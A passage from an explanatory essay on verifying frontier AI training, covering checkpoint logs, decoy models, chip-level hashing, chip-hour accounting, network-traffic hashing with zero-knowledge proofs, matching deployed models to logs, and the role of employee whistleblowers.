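Some developers may object that opening a commitment would reveal trade secrets. Using a neutral computing cluster that releases only a verdict would address much of that objection. Depositing copies with a third party, as shabda proposes for predictions, would prevent the developer from refusing to open the commitment, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from. George acknowledges a similar weakness in the prediction app, where one person with access to the database and the server could read the sealed claims early. A reasonable compromise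 would be to deposit the records and salts with the third party and leave the weights with the developer.

### When a decoy is still worth the price

These rules prevent decoys that take no extra effort, or at least make them very risky. A developer that still wants a decoy has to train a real model, log it on schedule, link every record, keep the files, and name that model as its best from the beginning. It must also keep its true main run entirely out of the log, because the verifier could demand to see any entry.

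The price of a decoy depends on how impressive it has to be. A developer that devoted a tenth of its 100,000 chips to one for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $43 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A regulator that knew how many chips the developer owned would expect a flagship model of a certain size, so a much cheaper decoy might attract attention.

Some developers could afford this. Three months of secret progress might be worth far more than $43 million to a company that feared losing its lead, or to a government that wanted a military advantage. The decoy may also pay for itself. AI companies sell small, inexpensive models alongside their largest ones, and a company that wanted a small model anyway could present it as its flagship during the pause and sell it afterwards. The company would spend nothing extra on the decoy, though it would risk being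 discovered.

However, the decoy does little to hide the other 90,000 chips. If the developer says they are all training the declared model, that model should be progressing about ten times as fast as it is. If the developer says they are idle, their electricity use should have fallen.

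## What can reveal a model that was never logged?

A developer can hide its main model without a decoy by leaving it out of the log. Two developers could have identical logs of one run of 360 checkpoints, keep every file and open every entry on request. One may have trained nothing else, while the other has also trained a larger model in another building and never published a hash of it. Every inclusion proof, opening and re-execution would give the same result for both, so no test of the logged material could tell them apart.

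Evidence of an unlogged model has to come from a source the developer doesn't control, because a developer that leaves a training run out of the log will leave it out of its other records too. Large runs leave traces elsewhere because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks, draw electricity, send data between machines and need staff. The developer will probably also want to use the model, which can leave further traces.

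*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two parts: checking that the work a developer declares is accurate and lawful, and checking that there is no undeclared work, on either known or hidden chips. A checkpoint log helps with the declared work. But a developer who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is about as good as its weakest check. If re-execution catches 99% of false records but inspectors have only a 5% chance of finding a secret cluster, the developer would do better to build the cluster than to falsify records.

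### Hashes saved by the chips

In Shavit's design, the chips themselves record what they were training. Each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, called a shard. The process has four steps:

1. At a random moment, so that the developer can't swap in an innocent model beforehand, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard to the developer's storage.
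2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.
3. The developer must supply a matching training record for each hash.
4. The verifier tests, on a neutral cluster, whether that record really leads to that shard.

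A checkpoint log would make the last step easier. If a chip saved its hash at 2 p.m. and the log has checkpoints from noon and 6 p.m., the verifier can load the noon checkpoint, repeat two hours of training and compare the relevant piece of the result with the shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so it won't match the wrong run by chance. If the shard matches none of the logged runs, the developer has to explain what the chip was doing.

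Inspectors also have to examine some of the chips in person, because the developer keeps them for years, and hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections and make it send false reports. Most of these attacks leave damage that inspectors could find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors also check the serial number to confirm that the developer still has the chip and hasn't sold it to someone outside the scheme. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

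Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect any training run of about 10²⁵ operations, anywhere in the world, with 90% probability within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, and the inspection work grows with the number of chips.

Inspectors can draw a fair sample only if they know about every chip, so governments would have to keep a directory that records each chip's owner, starting at the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, which makes such a directory more practical. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would need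 exemptions, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer let inspectors monitor.

Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside AI chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

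### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting works with existing chips. The verifier adds up the work in the log and asks whether it explains how long the developer's chips were running. In Baker and colleagues' version, electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier calculates:

chip-hours explained = logged operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

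Suppose a developer ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and useful training work achieves 40% of that peak speed, a share called utilisation. The log contains one run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken about 174 million chip-hours. The other 42 million would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a hundred times as many as were used to train Chinchilla. The developer would have to show that it spent those hours on something else, such as answering customers' questions.

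The result depends heavily on utilisation. If the developer has secretly reached 50%, its logged run used only 139 million chip-hours, and it can use another 35 million for hidden training that the verifier will count as explained. The verifier should therefore assume the best utilisation that anyone could achieve. But an honest developer that manages only 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of the chip-hours its run used. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed utilisation.

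A verifier who estimates operations directly from power use may be unable to tell hidden work from repeated calculations. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be innocent repetition or undeclared work. The verifier could instead check whether the rise and fall of power use fits the declared job, though a developer might be able to imitate the pattern in fewer chip-hours.

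A developer could also inflate the explained hours by logging nearly the same run twice, or by submitting code full of pointless calculations that its chips never performed. The verifier therefore has to check for duplicates, examine the code and rerun samples of the logged work before counting any of it.

Much of a large developer's computing goes to running finished models, and a checkpoint log doesn't cover that work. The developer could send the verifier a hash of each batch of customers' questions and the model's answers, and the verifier could pick some batches at random without seeing their contents. The developer would keep those batches so that the verifier could later repeat them on a neutral cluster. The hash has to cover the answers as well as the questions. Otherwise, the developer could run the full model only for the selected batches and use one that needs less computing for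 the rest. Baker and colleagues estimate that even storing all the usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

Chips can be left out of the calculation if they physically can't join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but it couldn't exchange training updates with other groups fast enough to be useful. Inspectors could check the cabling in person and by camera without seeing any code. But the limits would hinder permitted work with images and video, and they could become ineffective if methods of training across slow connections improve.

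This accounting covers only chips that the verifier knows about. Satellite pictures can help find a secret data centre, but one underwater or inside an ordinary-looking factory would be hard to spot. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the time they are made, especially as developers learn to spread one run over many small sites. Even on known chips, Baker and colleagues aim to catch only violations that use thousands of chips for months. Smaller ones could fall within the margin of error.

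### Recording the traffic between machines

When a model is trained across many servers, the servers must constantly exchange data. A device on the cables can record this traffic independently of what the developer reports. Storing all of it is impractical, since Baker and colleagues calculate that one device could fill a one-terabyte disk within seconds. The device can avoid this problem by keeping only hashes of the traffic.

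*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining such devices with a developer's own hashes. A zero-knowledge proof is data that convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information used in it. An earlier estimate was that proving a whole training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. The proposal avoids most of this computation by letting the chips train as usual and proving only small random samples of the work.

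Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the model's architecture, the data and the initial weights:

h = H(H(architecture) ‖ Merkle root of data ‖ Merkle root of initial weights)

The architecture file, which stays private, describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, the number format and the random seeds. To check that the file matches what the chips do, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer then trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows from the file.

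During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 hashes per step. Each step's hashes link to the previous step's hashes. The network devices also hash the data passing between servers. In the stronger version, the auditor owns these devices and installs them on the cables. The weaker version uses programmable network cards in the developer's own servers, which is easier to introduce but leaves more room for tampering.

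Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the devices because every other hash in the scheme comes from the developer. A developer could otherwise commit to "phantom computations", a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place on the cluster. The devices add the requirement that those hashes match traffic someone else recorded.

To check a stretch of training, the auditor first signs its last hash, so that the developer can't change anything before that point. The auditor then chooses a step, one of its intermediate results and 4,605 random positions within that result. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof that the numbers at those positions match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation. If the numbers came over the network, they must also match the device's hash. When 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance of missing them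 all is:

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

A subtler change, affecting 0.1% of the numbers, would take about 46,000 positions to catch with the same confidence.

The simplest test for unlogged training compares step counts and needs no proof. Each step of a multi-server run involves a round of exchanges, so the devices can count the steps. If the developer's chain of hashes has 100,000 steps but the devices counted 130,000, the developer trained for 30,000 undeclared steps.

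Detecting undeclared data takes more checks. A developer that trained on twice as much data as it had committed to would use unlisted examples in half of its steps. Seven random checks would expose this with a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁷, or just over 99%. If it had added only a tenth more data, the auditor would need 49 checks to reach 99%.

### Cost, timetable and gaps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% when they tested it using a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. The overhead was highest for long texts. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. Nobody has tested the whole system on a large cluster, and the overhead would be higher for one common way of dividing a model among chips until someone writes new communication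 software for it.

The proofs themselves would be cheap if the auditor mostly asked for small ones. About 10,600 checks would cost roughly $326,000, but only ten of them would be proofs of a complete training step. Each of those ten would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours.

The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. The same authors estimate that developing special verification chips would take six to ten years. The shorter timetable depends on progress with thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the part of training that calculates how each weight should change. Nobody had done this for a full language model in the number formats that chips actually use, and if it proved impossible, the scheme would need a redesign. Another problem is that chips occasionally make silent errors. A training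 run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might contain between a hundred and a thousand of these errors, and a single one looks the same as deliberate tampering.

The design covers only the pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts. The choice of parts depends on the data, so the developer can't fix it in advance. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, work this way. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Anthropic halted in 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat both as later extensions, and suggest starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can score.

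The design also doesn't cover runs that span several data centres, and the devices can't monitor traffic between chips inside one server. Nor can the devices detect a cluster where nobody has installed them, so the auditor still needs a way to find all the developer's chips.

### Matching a deployed model to the log

A hidden model has little value until somebody uses it, so a regulator could require every model in large-scale use to have a training history in the log. Baker and colleagues include this requirement among their possible checks.

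Scher and Thiergart describe how a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, could confirm that a developer uses the same weights in its product as in its safety tests. The same method could check the product against the log. Approved code in the protected area would hash the weights and release only the hash, and the verifier would search the log for a matching checkpoint or a declared conversion of one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

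Another method is to take a random sample of the product's answers, run the same questions through the logged model and compare the results. The answers can differ even when the product uses the logged model, because models choose some words at random and rounding varies between machines. The developer can remove most of these differences by recording the random seeds, running the questions in the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic.

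Both methods work only where the verifier can see the model in use. A developer could keep a secret model for its own research, or recognise the verifier's questions and answer them with a different model. It could also have the secret model write training data for a smaller one that it logs. The smaller model would match its log entry, even though much of its ability came from a model that was never logged.

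### What employees can add

Many people work on a large model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. Any of them could report a hidden run, and a log gives them a definite record to check. An engineer who spent three months on a run can notice that it's missing from the log without knowing which rules apply.

The public entries may contain too little for employees to spot a missing model, since "run 7" could refer to any model. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the developer's confidential declarations on a supervised computer. The verifier would hash the file and check the result against the hash the developer had submitted. All relevant staff would make regular visits of equal length to the verifier's office, so that the developer couldn't tell who had reported something.

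A developer could limit a secret project to a few trusted people, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. But hiding a run from chip inspectors or network devices also takes people, any of whom could report it, so whistleblowers make the technical checks harder to evade.

### Should developers start before the other checks exist?

Most of this outside evidence is not yet available. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that data centres could start keeping registries of training records within a year. They expected re-execution in a data centre that both sides trust to be one to five years away, and secure monitoring hardware to be two to five years away.

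The case for starting a log now is that nobody can backdate one later. If inspections begin in 2029, a developer that has logged its checkpoints since 2026 will have three years of dated records. One that starts in 2029 can still hand over its old files, but it will have no independent proof of when it made them. Early entries also become more useful as other evidence about 2026 emerges, such as electricity bills, chip purchases and former employees' memories, because the developer can't change the entries to fit it.

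The case against a log without outside checks is that it may persuade people that they know more than they do. A developer could truthfully announce that auditors had verified all of its thousands of entries, and many readers would conclude that the developer had trained no other models. A government might then put off inspections that it would otherwise have paid for. Shavit's warning that published records can't rule out undisclosed models is easily left out of a press release. Spending more on checking the logged runs could even make the problem worse, because the log would look more trustworthy while the chance of finding an unlogged run stayed the same.

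The second danger is a good reason to describe the log accurately, but not to delay it. Alongside its log entries, a developer could publish how many chips it controls and what share of their working hours went to the logged runs. In the earlier example, that share would be 174 million chip-hours out of 216 million. The developer would at first be the only source for these figures, but they would be dated, and an inspector could later check them against the electricity company's records.
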